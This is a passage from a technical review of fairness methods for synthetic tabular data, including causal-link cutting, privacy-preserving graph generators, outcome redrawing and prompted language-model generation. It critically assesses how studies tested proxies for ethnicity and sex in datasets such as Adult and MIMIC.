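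The substitute can also be a fixed value. If the death network treated every patient as not having Medicaid, the synthetic death rate would drop to 10 percent, and a model trained on the data would underestimate mortality. In other settings a fixed value is better. Van Breugel and colleagues altered a table of credit applications by refusing credit to members of one ethnic group with a set probability. Both kinds of substitute removed the direct effect of ethnicity, but random draws spread the unjustified refusals over everybody, and the synthetic data resembled the original unbiased data less closely than when the generator treated everyone as a member of the favoured group.

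If a designer cuts several arrows at once, the separately drawn substitute values can also be inconsistent. For example, the network that generates income might receive "husband" as the family role and "never married" as the marital status, a combination absent from its training data.

### The cuts for each definition

The best possible downstream model uses only the columns in the outcome's Markov boundary. These are the columns directly linked to the outcome and any other causes of the outcome's effects. Once a model has them, the remaining columns add nothing. Van Breugel and colleagues therefore require each column in the synthetic table's boundary to meet the fairness condition among *real* people, which gives a set of cuts for each definition:

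- **Unawareness.** Cut any link between ethnicity and the outcome. If both also influence a third column, cut one of the two arrows into that column.
- **Demographic parity.** Cut every link between the outcome and a column that is associated with ethnicity in the real data, whatever the reason for the association.
- **Conditional fairness.** Cut the links between the outcome and those columns that are still associated with ethnicity after allowing for the admissible features. Admissible features keep their links.

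The rule about a third column is less obvious than the others. Suppose that both death and ethnicity affect the length of a hospital stay, because some patients die early and one group goes home sooner. A short stay is then weaker evidence of death in that group, so the best predictor of death would use ethnicity as well as length of stay.

Demographic parity needs so many cuts because the downstream model makes predictions about real patients, whose insurance, postcode and age still vary with ethnicity. If the generator leaves a link from any of these columns to the outcome, the predictions will differ between groups unless several associations happen to cancel out. Cutting the arrow from ethnicity to insurance, rather than the one from insurance to the outcome, would leave the gap in place, as in the earlier example.

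On the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute, unawareness required cutting one causal link, from sex to income. Conditional fairness, with type of employer, education, occupation and weekly hours as admissible features, required cutting the links to income from sex, marital status and family role. Demographic parity required cutting the links from all seven of these features. In an intensive-care table where age, chronic illness and insurance differ between ethnic groups, cutting links to achieve parity would separate death from nearly everything that predicts it. Each patient in the generated data would have almost the same risk of death, so the table would be of little use for predicting mortality.

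Even the mildest cut removes more of ethnicity's direct effect than deleting the ethnicity column does. Suppose that being Black adds 4 points to the risk of death in the hospital, on top of the 10 points associated with Medicaid. If the hospital deletes ethnicity before training, the generator attributes part of the direct effect to insurance. By the same calculation as in the lender's example, the difference between patients with and without Medicaid becomes 10 + 4 × 0.44, or about 11.7 points. If DECAF keeps ethnicity and cuts its arrow to death, the difference stays at 10.

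### When the graph is wrong

Van Breugel and colleagues did not know the true graphs for their datasets, so they used graphs that algorithms had inferred from the data. Using inferred graphs is less risky for fairness definitions based on association, because the generator can reproduce the data from any graph that implies no false independence. The direction of the arrows matters more for definitions based on directed routes.

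To test the effect of errors in the graph, they randomly removed, added and reversed arrows in a 40-arrow graph of the credit data, running each experiment ten times. Removing arrows made the synthetic data less realistic, while adding or reversing them did little harm. The unawareness version still removed the direct bias they had planted. But they never added an arrow between ethnicity and a column that led to credit approval, because they wanted to hold the indirect bias constant. The test therefore shows little about the effect of failing to recognise a proxy, which is the most important error for proxies.

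Suppose the graph in the hospital example has no arrow from ethnicity to insurance. The generator then produces insurance without using ethnicity, so 18 percent of both groups have Medicaid in the synthetic data. The designer also sees no reason to cut the arrow from insurance to death. This produces the synthetic table described earlier, in which insurance is unrelated to ethnicity but the downstream model keeps the whole 4-point gap. If the graph instead lacks the arrow from insurance to death, the generator removes that link by accident and loses only accuracy. The first error is more dangerous, but for demographic parity a designer can guard against it without any causal knowledge by measuring each column's association with ethnicity in the real records.

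### Excluding pairs of columns before fitting

Cutting causal links does not seem to require a neural network. Van Breugel and colleagues suggest that other generators could replace the GAN, and Golob and colleagues ask whether cutting works in any generator that builds rows from a graph, including an undirected graph fitted to noisy counts.

PreFair, a system by Pujol and colleagues, uses an undirected graph of this kind. It offers differential privacy, which guarantees that adding or removing one person's record barely changes the output. This requires adding noise to every statistic taken from the real data, and the noise grows with the number of statistics. The method on which PreFair builds therefore counts combinations of values for only a few pairs of columns. To choose them, it scores how strongly each pair is associated and links the strongest pairs into a tree that connects every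 column without forming a loop. A statistical model fitted to the counts produces the synthetic rows.

PreFair's only change is to discard, before building the tree, every pair that joins an outcome to an inadmissible column. Pujol and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that searches for the best fair tree, but this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly for large tables. The algorithm took up to ten times as long as the simple version. It also has to measure every pair, which makes each measurement noisier, and it often produced worse data.

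Suppose a hospital declares serious illness admissible but not insurance, and PreFair links ethnicity to insurance, insurance to illness and illness to death. In the synthetic data, insurance is still associated with ethnicity, and it is associated with death only as far as illness accounts for the association. If illness is recorded only as present or absent, the correlation between Medicaid and death is the product of their correlations with illness. If illness has a correlation of 0.2 with Medicaid and 0.4 with death, the synthetic correlation between Medicaid and death is 0.08, compared with 0.12 in the example's real records. A model that has both the illness and insurance columns should learn to ignore insurance, but a model that has only insurance would still use it as a substitute for illness.

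Pujol and colleagues trained small neural networks on the synthetic data and tested them on real people's records. In their overview, the parity gap was 63 to 66 percent of the unmodified method's gap on Adult, COMPAS and a larger census dataset. Accuracy was almost unchanged on the census datasets and fell by about 14 percent on COMPAS. Their detailed COMPAS results show the gap falling further, from 0.25 to 0.075 at the same privacy setting, and Pujol and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. Some gap should remain because the admissible features also differ between groups.

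Ghahramanpour and Milani found that discarding pairs in advance loses useful information. Their system, PrivCI, builds the tree one pair at a time and rejects a pair only if it would complete a path from the protected attribute to the outcome that avoids the admissible features. Its synthetic data was as close to conditional fairness as PreFair's, and models trained on it had an AUC 0.04 to 0.10 higher on four of five datasets, with no difference on the fifth, Adult.

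This greater freedom can let bias pass through proxies. If PrivCI first links postcode to the outcome, it cannot then link postcode to ethnicity. The synthetic table satisfies conditional fairness, but a model trained on it learns to use postcode, which is still associated with ethnicity among real people. PreFair would not have allowed the link between postcode and the outcome. PrivCI tends to link the most strongly related pairs of columns first, so the risk is greatest for columns that predict the outcome better than they predict ethnicity, as many clinical measurements do.

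In Ghahramanpour and Milani's COMPAS experiment, age was the only admissible feature and the number of prior offences was inadmissible. PrivCI could link prior offences to reoffending as long as it did not link them to race, which may explain part of its accuracy advantage there. The fairness tests are inconclusive because they measured the remaining dependence in the synthetic data and the difference in error rates between groups for downstream models, but not the parity gap on real people. PrivCI's difference in error rates was significantly smaller than PreFair's on two of the five datasets.

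### Redrawing the outcome

An analyst can also leave the features alone and change only the outcome. Krchova, Platzer and Tiwald (2023), in *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data*, do this after an ordinary generator has produced its rows, so the user can choose the protected attribute, the outcome and the strength of the correction without retraining the generator. They proceed as follows:

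1. Train a classifier on the synthetic data to predict the probability p of a favourable outcome for every record.
2. Calculate 100 evenly spaced quantiles of p in each group.
3. Fit a linear function f that maps the disadvantaged group's quantiles onto those of the advantaged group.
4. Replace each disadvantaged person's probability with λ·f(p) + (1 − λ)·p, where λ sets the strength of the correction from 0 to 1.
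5. Draw a new outcome for that person using the new probability.

The aim is demographic parity at every cut-off, because a downstream model usually produces a score and its user may choose any cut-off between negative and positive predictions. Krchova and colleagues therefore averaged the parity gap on real people over 101 cut-offs from 0 to 1. They tested four kinds of downstream model on Adult and on a Dutch census in which the outcome is a prestigious occupation, with sex as the protected attribute in both. The table gives the results for the best model on each dataset.

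| Training data | Adult, parity gap | Adult, AUC | Dutch census, parity gap | Dutch census, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.198 | 0.929 | 0.288 | 0.914 |
| Synthetic, λ = 0 | 0.198 | 0.920 | 0.291 | 0.911 |
| Synthetic, λ = 0.5 | 0.094 | 0.911 | 0.140 | 0.901 |
| Synthetic, λ = 1 | 0.013 | 0.889 | 0.019 | 0.864 |

On Adult, the full correction reduced the gap from 0.19–0.20 to 0.01–0.02 across all four models and lowered the AUC by about 4 points. On the Dutch data, the AUC fell by 5 or 6 points. Going from λ = 0 to λ = 0.5 on Adult removed about half the gap and lowered the AUC by 0.9 points, while removing the other half lowered it by another 2.2 points.

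Krchova and colleagues warn against "naively fair synthetic data", which satisfies parity, although models trained on it do not. Their example is a dataset made by resampling members of the disadvantaged group who had favourable outcomes until the groups have equal rates of such outcomes.

A simplified version of the Adult data shows how this can fail. Suppose a model's predicted chance of a high income is spread evenly between 0 and 60 percent for men and between 0 and 22 percent for women, which gives averages of 30 and 11 percent, as in the real data. With a cut-off of 50 percent, the model labels one man in six a high earner and no women. Copying the records of high-earning women until they make up 30 percent of women multiplies every woman's odds by about 3.5. The highest predicted chance for any woman rises only to 49 percent, so the model still selects one man in six and no women.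 Mapping the quantiles instead multiplies each woman's probability by 60/22, and one woman in six then passes the cut-off.

This benefit depends on whether the downstream model can tell who belongs to which group. Krchova and colleagues report dropping two columns from the Adult data, neither of which was sex, so their models could presumably learn a separate relationship for women. Without the sex column, a model could still have used family role, whose values include "husband" and "wife".

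A model without the ethnicity column has much weaker clues to whose risk was lowered. In the hospital example, matching Black patients' risks to those of White patients lowers their death rate from 15 to 11 percent. The whole change falls on Black patients with Medicaid, whose risk drops from 20 to 12 percent, while White patients with Medicaid stay at 20 percent. A downstream model that sees only insurance learns the average for everyone on Medicaid, 15.6 percent, and 10 percent for everyone else. Its predictions for real patients retain 2.2 points of the original 4-point gap between Black and White patients. Better proxies for ethnicity would help here, because the model could use them to work out whose risk to lower.

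The method also changes how often the outcome occurs overall, because it moves one group's rate to the other's. The hospital's synthetic table would contain 22 deaths among 200 Black patients instead of 30. If the eight missing deaths reflect real illness, a model trained on the table will underestimate Black patients' risk of death.

### Equal group sizes

Rebalancing gives each group the same number of synthetic records. *Synthcity* (2023), a synthetic data library, treats it as a remedy for groups with too few records and distinguishes it from removing bias in the data itself. Nagesh and colleagues nevertheless rely on it for demographic parity in FairDiffuseVQVAE. They train an autoencoder that compresses each row into a short series of entries from a learned codebook. To generate a row, they pick one of the two protected groups with equal probability, decode randomly chosen codebook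 entries into a rough first version, and refine it with a diffusion model conditioned on the protected attribute.

A short calculation shows why the even draw does not give parity "by construction". If the model has learned each group's distribution correctly, the synthetic probabilities Pr′ are

Pr′(S = s, Y = 1) = ½ · Pr(Y = 1 | S = s),

Pr′(Y = 1 | S = s) = ½ · Pr(Y = 1 | S = s) / ½ = Pr(Y = 1 | S = s).

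Each group keeps its original outcome rate. To achieve parity, the generator would also have to draw the outcome independently of the group, as Yang and colleagues' generator does.

The formula that Nagesh and colleagues give for the remaining gap agrees with this, because it is simply the difference between the two groups' average predictions. They argue that a technique called classifier-free guidance shrinks that difference. At each step, guidance combines the network's output when it knows the group, D_s, with its output when it does not, D₀:

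D = D₀ + w · (D_s − D₀).

With a guidance weight w of 0, the groups would be identical, and with w = 1 the model reproduces each group as it learned it. A larger value would tend to push the groups further apart. The method requires w to be at least 1, and the experiments use exactly 1, so guidance has no effect in them.

The models trained on this data still had smaller gaps than models trained on real data. The next table gives the parity ratio, calculated as Yang and colleagues did, and the equalised odds ratio, which similarly compares error rates. A ratio of 1 means the groups are equal. The table also gives the AUC for TabSyn, the diffusion model without a fairness mechanism, for comparison.

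| | Adult | Bank Marketing | COMPAS | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity ratio, real data | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Parity ratio, FairDiffuseVQVAE | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Equalised odds ratio, real data | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Equalised odds ratio, FairDiffuseVQVAE | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| AUC, TabSyn | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| AUC, FairDiffuseVQVAE | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

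The 15-point loss of AUC may explain much of the improvement, since the table shows that predictions were fairest on COMPAS, where they were close to guesswork, and least fair on Adult, where they were best. The parity ratio also varied widely between the three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.24. Nagesh and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical guarantee and did not test attributes with several values, such as race.

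The average parity ratio of only 0.48 that they report for Yang and colleagues' model may be the result of a copying error. Their figures for that model on Bank Marketing and COMPAS are identical to those for TabDDPM, a diffusion model with no fairness mechanism.

The last table applies the mechanisms to the hospital example, assuming each works perfectly. The final column is again the gap in predicted deaths among real patients for a downstream model that uses only insurance.

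| Synthetic data | Medicaid, Black / White | Deaths, Black / White | Difference in death rate, Medicaid vs. others | Gap among real patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance–death link cut | 50% / 10% | 11.8% / 11.8% | 0 points | 0 points |
| Ethnicity–insurance link missing | 18% / 18% | 11.8% / 11.8% | 10 points | 4 points |
| Outcomes redrawn by quantile | 50% / 10% | 11% / 11% | 5.6 points | 2.2 points |
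| Black survivors resampled | 49% / 10% | 11% / 11% | 7.3 points | 2.9 points |
| Equal group sizes | 50% / 10% | 15% / 11% | 10 points | 4 points |

Only the first dataset protects real patients from this model, and it does so by discarding everything that insurance could contribute to predicting death.

### Language models prompted to write fair records

A large language model can write synthetic records after seeing a few real ones, without training on the full table. In *FairTabGen*, Nagesh, Shakibhamedan and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 examples from a MIMIC-IV cohort of 418,640 records. The columns were race (Black or White), age, gender, a score for chronic illness, whether the admission was planned, and 20 common diagnoses. The outcome was a stay of more than four days. Their prompt named race as the sensitive attribute and told the model to produce data that "mirrors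 the given examples in causal fairness". This is an instruction to reproduce the relationships in the examples, including any unfair ones, and nothing in the prompt tells the model to remove them.

The model nevertheless raised the share of Black patients from 18 percent in the real data to 49 percent in the synthetic data. Classifiers trained on the synthetic records and tested on real ones had a parity gap of 0.001, compared with 0.065 for classifiers trained on real data. But their AUC was 0.64, compared with 0.85 for those trained on real data, so weak prediction may again account for the small gap. In the same comparison, DECAF had a gap of 0.012 and an AUC of 0.82.

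The experiment provides almost no evidence about proxies. The table had no column for insurance or postcode, and the researchers did not test how well the diagnoses predicted race before or after generation. If they drew the 200 examples in proportion to group size, only about 36 were Black patients. With so few, the standard error for the share who have a common diagnosis is as much as 8 percentage points. Any finer relationship between race and illness in the output would have to come from what GPT-4o had learned elsewhere, which might include stereotypes.

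*FairCauseSyn* (Nagesh, Wang and Rahmani, 2025) added a check to this procedure. The system compares each batch of generated records with requirements for fairness and realism, and revises the prompt if a batch fails. The researchers used records of 299 heart-failure patients, with sex as the protected attribute and death as the outcome. Like Plečko and colleagues, they split the difference in deaths between men and women into direct, indirect and confounded parts, with age as the confounder. Clinical measurements, and any proxy among them, belong to the indirect part.

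The indirect part was −0.047 in the real data and almost zero in the synthetic data, while the direct part hardly changed, from −0.048 to −0.043. The checks may have removed the indirect route, or the language model may have failed to reproduce how clinical measurements relate to sex and death; the evaluation is not enough to tell which. For an ordinary classifier, the indirect part was −0.022 with synthetic training data and −0.016 with real data, so the improvement did not carry over to predictions.

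The paper's main result, a 70 percent reduction in bias, refers only to the direct part of the bias, after the researchers had also applied a separate fairness algorithm to the classifiers. That part shrank from −0.007 with real training data to −0.002 with synthetic data, a difference of half a percentage point. With only 299 patients, the overall gap between the sexes was indistinguishable from zero, at −0.012 with a standard deviation of 0.054.

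## Adding an artificial proxy to test a generator

Real columns make it hard to judge whether a generator has handled a proxy properly, because nobody knows exactly how insurance or postcode relates to ethnicity and to the outcome. A researcher can instead add an artificial column, drawing its values at random with probabilities that depend on the protected attribute, and check what the generator does with it. Tiwald et al. and Ramachandranpillai et al. each ran this test on their own generators and concluded that their methods handle proxies. But the design of the column made that result nearly certain, so it is weak evidence of how the generators would treat a real proxy.

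### The two experiments

Tiwald and colleagues added a column called "proxy" to the Adult census data, set to 1 for 90 percent of women and 10 percent of men. They trained their generator with its usual penalty on the income gap between the sexes, which did not use the new column, and compared correlation plots of the real and synthetic data. In the synthetic data, sex and the new column were still strongly correlated, but each was much less correlated with income. In a longer account of the same work, Ebert and Soukup, two of the paper's authors, describe both correlations with income as "almost reduced to noise level". Tiwald and colleagues conclude that the parity penalty "successfully accounts for (hidden) proxy attributes".

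Neither account gives the correlations as numbers, but they can be estimated from the design. About a third of the people in the Adult data are women, and 11 percent of women and 31 percent of men have high incomes. Ignoring signs, the correlation should be about 0.78 between sex and the column, 0.22 between sex and income, and 0.17 between the column and income. In the paper's main experiment, the shares of high earners among the two sexes in the synthetic data were 22 and 25 percent. With the same shares here, both correlations with income would fall to about 0.03.

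Ramachandranpillai and colleagues used a stronger version of the same design on MIMIC-III. Their column, S-proxy, equalled 1 for 95 percent of Black patients and 5 percent of White patients. In Bt-GAN's synthetic data, S-proxy remained as strongly correlated with ethnicity as before, while the correlation of both with mortality fell "to a great extent". They show this result only in a plot and give no figures in the text. They also don't specify which measure of mortality they used, how many times they trained the generator, or which values they gave the fifth of patients who were neither Black nor White.

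The figures would matter because the original correlations with mortality were probably small. Among real patients, their downstream model's predictions of death differed by 3 to 5 percentage points between Black and White patients. If the gap in actual deaths was similar, ethnicity's correlation with mortality was about 0.03 to 0.05 and the added column's was 0.02 to 0.04, although they describe the relationship as strong. In a table of 4,000 patients, roughly the number of Black and White patients they held out for testing, chance alone produces correlations of about 0.016. A plot would not show clearly that such a small correlation had fallen.

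### Why the proxy's link to the outcome had to weaken

The covariance of two yes/no columns is the numerator of their correlation. The law of total covariance splits it into two parts:

cov(P, Y) = E[cov(P, Y | S)] + cov(E[P | S], E[Y | S]).

The within-group part, E[cov(P, Y | S)], is the average covariance between proxy and outcome among people of the same ethnicity. The between-group part exists because the groups differ in both the proxy and the outcome.

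S-proxy has no within-group part. The researchers drew its values by chance from ethnicity alone, so among Black patients those with a 1 are no more likely to die than those with a 0, apart from random variation. The between-group part is easy to calculate. With S = 1 for Black patients, the average of the column is

E[P | S] = 0.05 + 0.90·S,

so that

cov(P, Y) = 0 + 0.90 · cov(S, Y).

The artificial proxy's covariance with mortality is exactly 0.9 times that of ethnicity. In the Adult experiment, the factor is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. If a generator removes the link between ethnicity and mortality and otherwise copies the proxy faithfully, the proxy's link to mortality also disappears.

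A natural proxy such as insurance also covaries with the outcome within ethnic groups, because patients on Medicaid may be sicker than other patients of the same ethnicity. In the hospital example, this within-group part makes up 83 percent of the covariance between Medicaid and death, and closing the ethnic gap in deaths need not change it. The within-group part makes real proxies difficult, and the two experiments left it out.

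The test can still catch one kind of failure, in which a generator confuses ethnicity with the very similar S-proxy and learns that deaths depend on S-proxy. The generator could then satisfy a parity penalty by lowering every Black patient's risk by a fixed amount, which would create a link between S-proxy and death within ethnic groups that the real data lacked. If this happened in the hospital example, a column like S-proxy would keep 37 percent of its covariance with death even though the ethnic gap was zero. The reported results suggest that neither generator made this mistake, at least with one strong proxy.

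The artificial column can also make a generator look better in tests of downstream models. In the earlier example, a model that used only insurance still had a gap of 3.2 points among real patients after training on data generated with an ideal parity penalty. If the table also contained a column like S-proxy, the model could use it in place of the missing ethnicity column and learn that Black patients' risk had been lowered. The gap would shrink to about 0.9 points. Since real tables have no such column, tests that add one should train downstream models both with and without it.

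### The conflict with Bt-GAN's objective

Tiwald and colleagues' penalty covers only sex and income, so a remaining link between sex and the proxy is expected. The stated aim of Bt-GAN is to make the whole generated row independent of ethnicity, so the correlation with the proxy in the plot conflicts with that aim.

A weak estimator is an unlikely explanation here, though it could explain a hidden dependence spread over many columns. This dependence is between two yes/no variables, and a network with eight units per layer can represent it easily. The weight of the penalty is a more likely explanation, although the reported weight of 0.5 should have had a visible effect. Suppose a simple two-network GAN trains perfectly with this weight on Black and White patients in the cohort's proportions, and its discriminator also sees ethnicity, which favours keeping the link. The best compromise would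 then be a column that is true for about 50 percent of Black patients and 8 percent of White patients, and its correlation with ethnicity would fall from 0.78 to about 0.4.

Bt-GAN has three networks and extra sampling steps, so this calculation is only a guide. But any active penalty should weaken the correlation somewhat, because a very small change to the column lowers the penalty and barely reduces realism. An unchanged correlation therefore suggests that the penalty hardly acted on the column. Ramachandranpillai and colleagues may have left the column out of the rows they gave the estimator, or training may have stopped well short of the optimum.

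### What the leakage table measures

Ramachandranpillai and colleagues also tested for leakage with ethnicity classifiers, using a method from image recognition. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained one classifier to predict whether a photograph showed a man or a woman from its labels alone, such as those for the objects in it, and another to predict the same thing from a recognition model's outputs. The first classifier's accuracy is called dataset leakage, and the second's is called model leakage. The data for both classifiers had equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be 50 percent accurate.

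In the hospital version, the labels were deaths in intensive care, and a logistic regression made the predictions. Bt-GAN's leakage was close to 50 percent on both measures. HealthGAN, which has no fairness term, and FairGAN scored above 60 percent.

| Generator | Accuracy from labels | Gap in death rates needed for that accuracy | Accuracy from predictions | Reported gap in predicted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
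| HealthGAN | 63.2% | 26 points | 65.4% | 33.1 points |
| FairGAN | 60.8% | 22 points | 63.0% | 0.5 points |
| Bt-GAN without sampling steps | 50.5% | 1 point | 49.2% | not given |
| Bt-GAN | 49.9% | 0 points | 48.3% | 0.0 points |

The third column can be used to check the second. With equally weighted groups, the most accurate guess at ethnicity from a single yes/no label is right with probability ½ + ½·|gap|, where the gap is the difference between the groups' death rates. If 15 percent of Black patients and 11 percent of White patients die, the guess is right 52 percent of the time. FairGAN's 60.8 percent would require a gap of 22 points in its synthetic deaths, yet the same paper reports a gap of half a point in the predictions of a model trained on them. On the real data, a classifier using the model's predictions scored 60 percent, although the gap in predicted deaths was only 3 points.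 That classifier may have seen probabilities, which carry more information than yes/no predictions, but a death label is only yes or no. The classifiers may have had other inputs, or the groups may not have been equally weighted, so the scores for HealthGAN and FairGAN are hard to interpret.

Bt-GAN's own scores are consistent with equal death rates in both groups, but they give no information about its proxies, because the classifiers' inputs did not include the patients' other columns. In the table with the artificial column, a classifier that predicted "Black" whenever S-proxy was 1 could reach a balanced accuracy of 95 percent.

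Wang and colleagues found that a dataset can contain gender cues that are not in its labels. When they sampled photographs so that every labelled action had equal numbers of men and women, gender could be predicted from the labels only 54 percent of the time. It could be predicted from the outputs of a model trained on those photographs 75 percent of the time, even though the model was not trained to predict gender. The researchers suggest that unlabelled features are responsible. For example, if children often appear in pictures of cooking, a model may associate them with cooking, and children appear more often with women than with men.

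Ramachandranpillai and colleagues also calculated bias amplification, the amount by which model leakage exceeds dataset leakage, but they didn't correct for the model's mistakes. These mistakes hide some of the information about gender, so Wang and colleagues first corrupted the true labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the model's predictions. In one of their datasets, leakage was 67.7 percent for the true labels and 70.5 percent for the model's predictions, an amplification of 2.7 points. Leakage for the corrupted labels was 60.5 percent, which raised the amplification to 9.9 points. Bt-GAN's amplification of −1.6 points is the difference between two scores at chance level.

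A test for proxies needs a classifier that takes the whole row as input, like those Xu, Yuan and colleagues used for FairGAN and Hyrup and colleagues used for FLIP. Hyrup and colleagues also measured how much the predicted values of every other column differed between the sexes. On the Adult data, PreFair was the only rival generator that noticeably reduced these differences in columns other than income, and only in some of them.

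### A more demanding test

To imitate a natural proxy, the researcher can draw the column from both the protected attribute and the outcome:

Pr(P = 1 | S, Y) = c + a·S + b·Y.

Here a sets how strongly the column reflects ethnicity and b how strongly it reflects death among patients of the same ethnicity. If g is the difference in death rates between the groups, the covariance becomes

cov(P, Y) = b · E[var(Y | S)] + (a + b·g) · cov(S, Y).

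In the hospital example, with c = 0.1, a = 0.4 and b = 0.2, the within-group part is 89 percent of the total. Varying a and b separately tests different things:

| Setting | Kind of column | What to look for in the synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 0 | Pure chance | Associations here measure the noise in the test |
| a = 0.6, b = 0 | The published design, slightly weaker | Whether the generator confuses the column with ethnicity |
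| a = 0, b = 0.2 | A clinical sign unrelated to ethnicity, except through the gap in deaths | Whether the generator destroys useful information |
| a = 0.4, b = 0.2 | A proxy that is also informative | How much of the within-group link remains |

Testing the proxy at intermediate strengths shows whether the generator fails gradually or only beyond a certain strength. Each result should include the column's association with ethnicity, its total association with the outcome, and its association with the outcome within each ethnic group. The total alone cannot distinguish a generator that closed the ethnic gap from one that also erased the column's clinical meaning.

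This recipe makes the column a consequence of death, which is harmless for a generator that learns only associations. But a generator such as DECAF removes arrows from a causal graph, so the column has to come before the outcome in that graph. The researcher would then draw the column from ethnicity and change the outcomes to match, for example by raising the risk of death by 5 percentage points for everyone who has the proxy.

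Weak proxies need a separate test, because a generator may detect one strong proxy but miss many weak ones. Suppose that 25 independent columns are each true for 55 percent of one group and 45 percent of the other. Guessing a person's group from one column is right 55 percent of the time, but a majority vote of all 25 is right 69 percent of the time. On the Adult data, *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection* (2023) reports that a classifier could still predict the sensitive attribute well after the researchers removed the features most strongly correlated with it. The test table should also include two columns that reveal ethnicity only in combination.

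**A control without the fairness term** is needed because ordinary generators also distort correlations, sometimes considerably. When Ramachandranpillai and colleagues trained their downstream model on HealthGAN's data, the gap in predicted hospital deaths between Black and White patients grew from 4.6 points to 15.4. Other generators may lose part of a correlation because their data are noisy, and the loss would look like a success for fairness. Ramachandranpillai and colleagues had a suitable control, since they trained Bt-GAN with the penalty's weight set to zero when choosing that weight, but they did not report what that version did to S-proxy.

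Golob and colleagues used the strictest version of this control. They paired every run with one that had no fairness mechanism but the same dataset, generator, privacy setting, fairness roles and random seed, then averaged the differences. They did this because the variation between seeds was about as large as the effects of the fairness mechanisms. For example, in generators that fit an undirected graph to noisy counts, cutting the direct link between the protected attribute and income changed the parity gap on the Adult data by −0.019 ± 0.022, so a single run could easily have shown an improvement or a deterioration.

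In a larger study of 11 datasets, they also tested how much of the improvement came from worse prediction alone. They scrambled the synthetic outcomes until downstream models lost as much accuracy as they had after the cuts. With TabPFN, a general-purpose model for tables, this noise achieved 98 percent of the gap reduction from the cuts for demographic parity, and 82 percent for conditional fairness. In a test with artificial proxies, scrambling the outcomes would show how much a column's link to the outcome weakens when the generator has only lost information.

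Each repeated run should redraw the artificial column. Bt-GAN's training set had 28,728 patients, of whom about 2,300 were Black. Only about 115 of them would have had S-proxy = 0, and perhaps a dozen of those died. The death rate among those 115 has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, so a single draw could by chance link the column to death among Black patients, which the design was meant to prevent. Tiwald and colleagues repeated their main experiment 50 times, and Ebert and Soukup report that the share of high earners varied by only 1.2 to 1.3 percentage points. Neither account gives the number of runs for the proxy test.

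The basic test needs 120 training runs, given four values of a, three of b, five seeds and a matched control for each run. Putting several artificial columns in one table would reduce that number, but the columns would also be proxies for one another.

### Studies that have done part of this

Other researchers have used most of these elements, though usually to test something other than how a generator treats a proxy. Van Breugel and colleagues came close with their altered credit data. They increased the probability of unjustified refusals step by step, repeated each experiment ten times and included DECAF without cuts as a control. Without the cuts, the downstream model became less accurate and less fair as this probability rose. But the bias they added ran directly from ethnicity to credit approval, so the experiment did not test a proxy.

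Krchova and colleagues varied the strength of the correction rather than that of a proxy. They used a strength of zero as a control and reported averages and standard deviations over ten synthetic datasets. On the Adult data, the control had almost the same parity gap as the real data, so the improvements at higher strengths came from the correction and not from a poor generator.

Studies of classifiers have gone further in designing proxies. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) raises the correlation between a feature and the protected attribute from 0 to 1, once where the feature contributes to the outcome and once where it does not. The two generator experiments lack this comparison, which the paper uses to evaluate methods of auditing models for discrimination.

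*Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) simulates many proxies at once. Its tables have 40,000 rows and 150 features, 50 of which are related to the protected attribute at a strength of 0.3 or 0.7. The protected group makes up 20 or 50 percent of the rows, and the outcome depends on the features either linearly or nonlinearly. The paper uses the tables to test fair classifiers, but a generator could be trained on them unchanged. The published code of Golob and colleagues would be convenient for this, since it already runs ten generators with and without each set of cuts.

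## How the correlation with mortality changes, and whether it should

When Ramachandranpillai and colleagues added an artificial proxy for ethnicity to MIMIC-III, Bt-GAN left the proxy correlated with ethnicity but weakened both columns' correlation with death. Correlations with death are small to begin with and can shrink without the data becoming fairer. Even a generator that equalises mortality across groups may produce data that works less well for one of them.

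### Correlations with a rare outcome

Imagine a hospital with 10,000 intensive-care patients, of whom 1,000 belong to an ethnic minority. Among the minority patients 12.4 percent die, and among the others 7.6 percent. The minority's risk is 63 percent higher, and at the others' rate 48 of its 124 deaths would not have happened. Yet the correlation between ethnicity and death is only

r = (0.124 − 0.076) · √[0.1 × 0.9 / (0.081 × 0.919)] = 0.048 × 1.10 ≈ 0.05.

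The correlation is low because most patients in both groups survive, so knowing a patient's ethnicity hardly helps predict whether they will die. It is a poor measure of how much more dangerous intensive care is for one group than for the other.

As with proxies, the correlation depends on the sizes of the groups, and it also depends on how common death is. With equal numbers in each group, the same two death rates would give a correlation of 0.08. With the original group sizes, if death were five times as common in both groups, at 62 and 38 percent, the minority's relative risk would be the same but the correlation would be 0.15. A report on synthetic data should therefore give the death rate in each group, and the difference and ratio between the two rates, with confidence intervals. In a test set with 400 minority patients and 3,600 others, the standard error of the 4.8-point difference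 is 1.7 points.

The figures also depend on which deaths the analyst counts, so two papers that report a correlation with mortality may be measuring different outcomes. Studies of MIMIC-III use deaths in intensive care, in hospital or within 30 days. *MedEqualizer* (Salarian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the database's in-hospital mortality as 40.57 percent. The usual figure is about 11 percent, so the paper's figure probably includes deaths long after discharge.

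### Why the correlation can fall

A correlation between ethnicity and death can fall because the generator has removed the difference between the groups, because deaths or minority patients are missing from the synthetic data, or because noise has weakened every relationship in it. The next table shows each case for the imaginary hospital.

| Synthetic data | Minority deaths | Other deaths | Ratio | All deaths | Correlation |
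|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful copy | 12.4% | 7.6% | 1.63 | 8.1% | 0.053 |
| Difference removed | 8.1% | 8.1% | 1.00 | 8.1% | 0 |
| Half the deaths turned into survivals | 6.2% | 3.8% | 1.63 | 4.0% | 0.037 |
| Minority share down from 10 to 6.5% | 12.4% | 7.6% | 1.63 | 7.9% | 0.044 |
| Random outcomes for half the patients | 10.2% | 7.8% | 1.31 | 8.1% | 0.026 |

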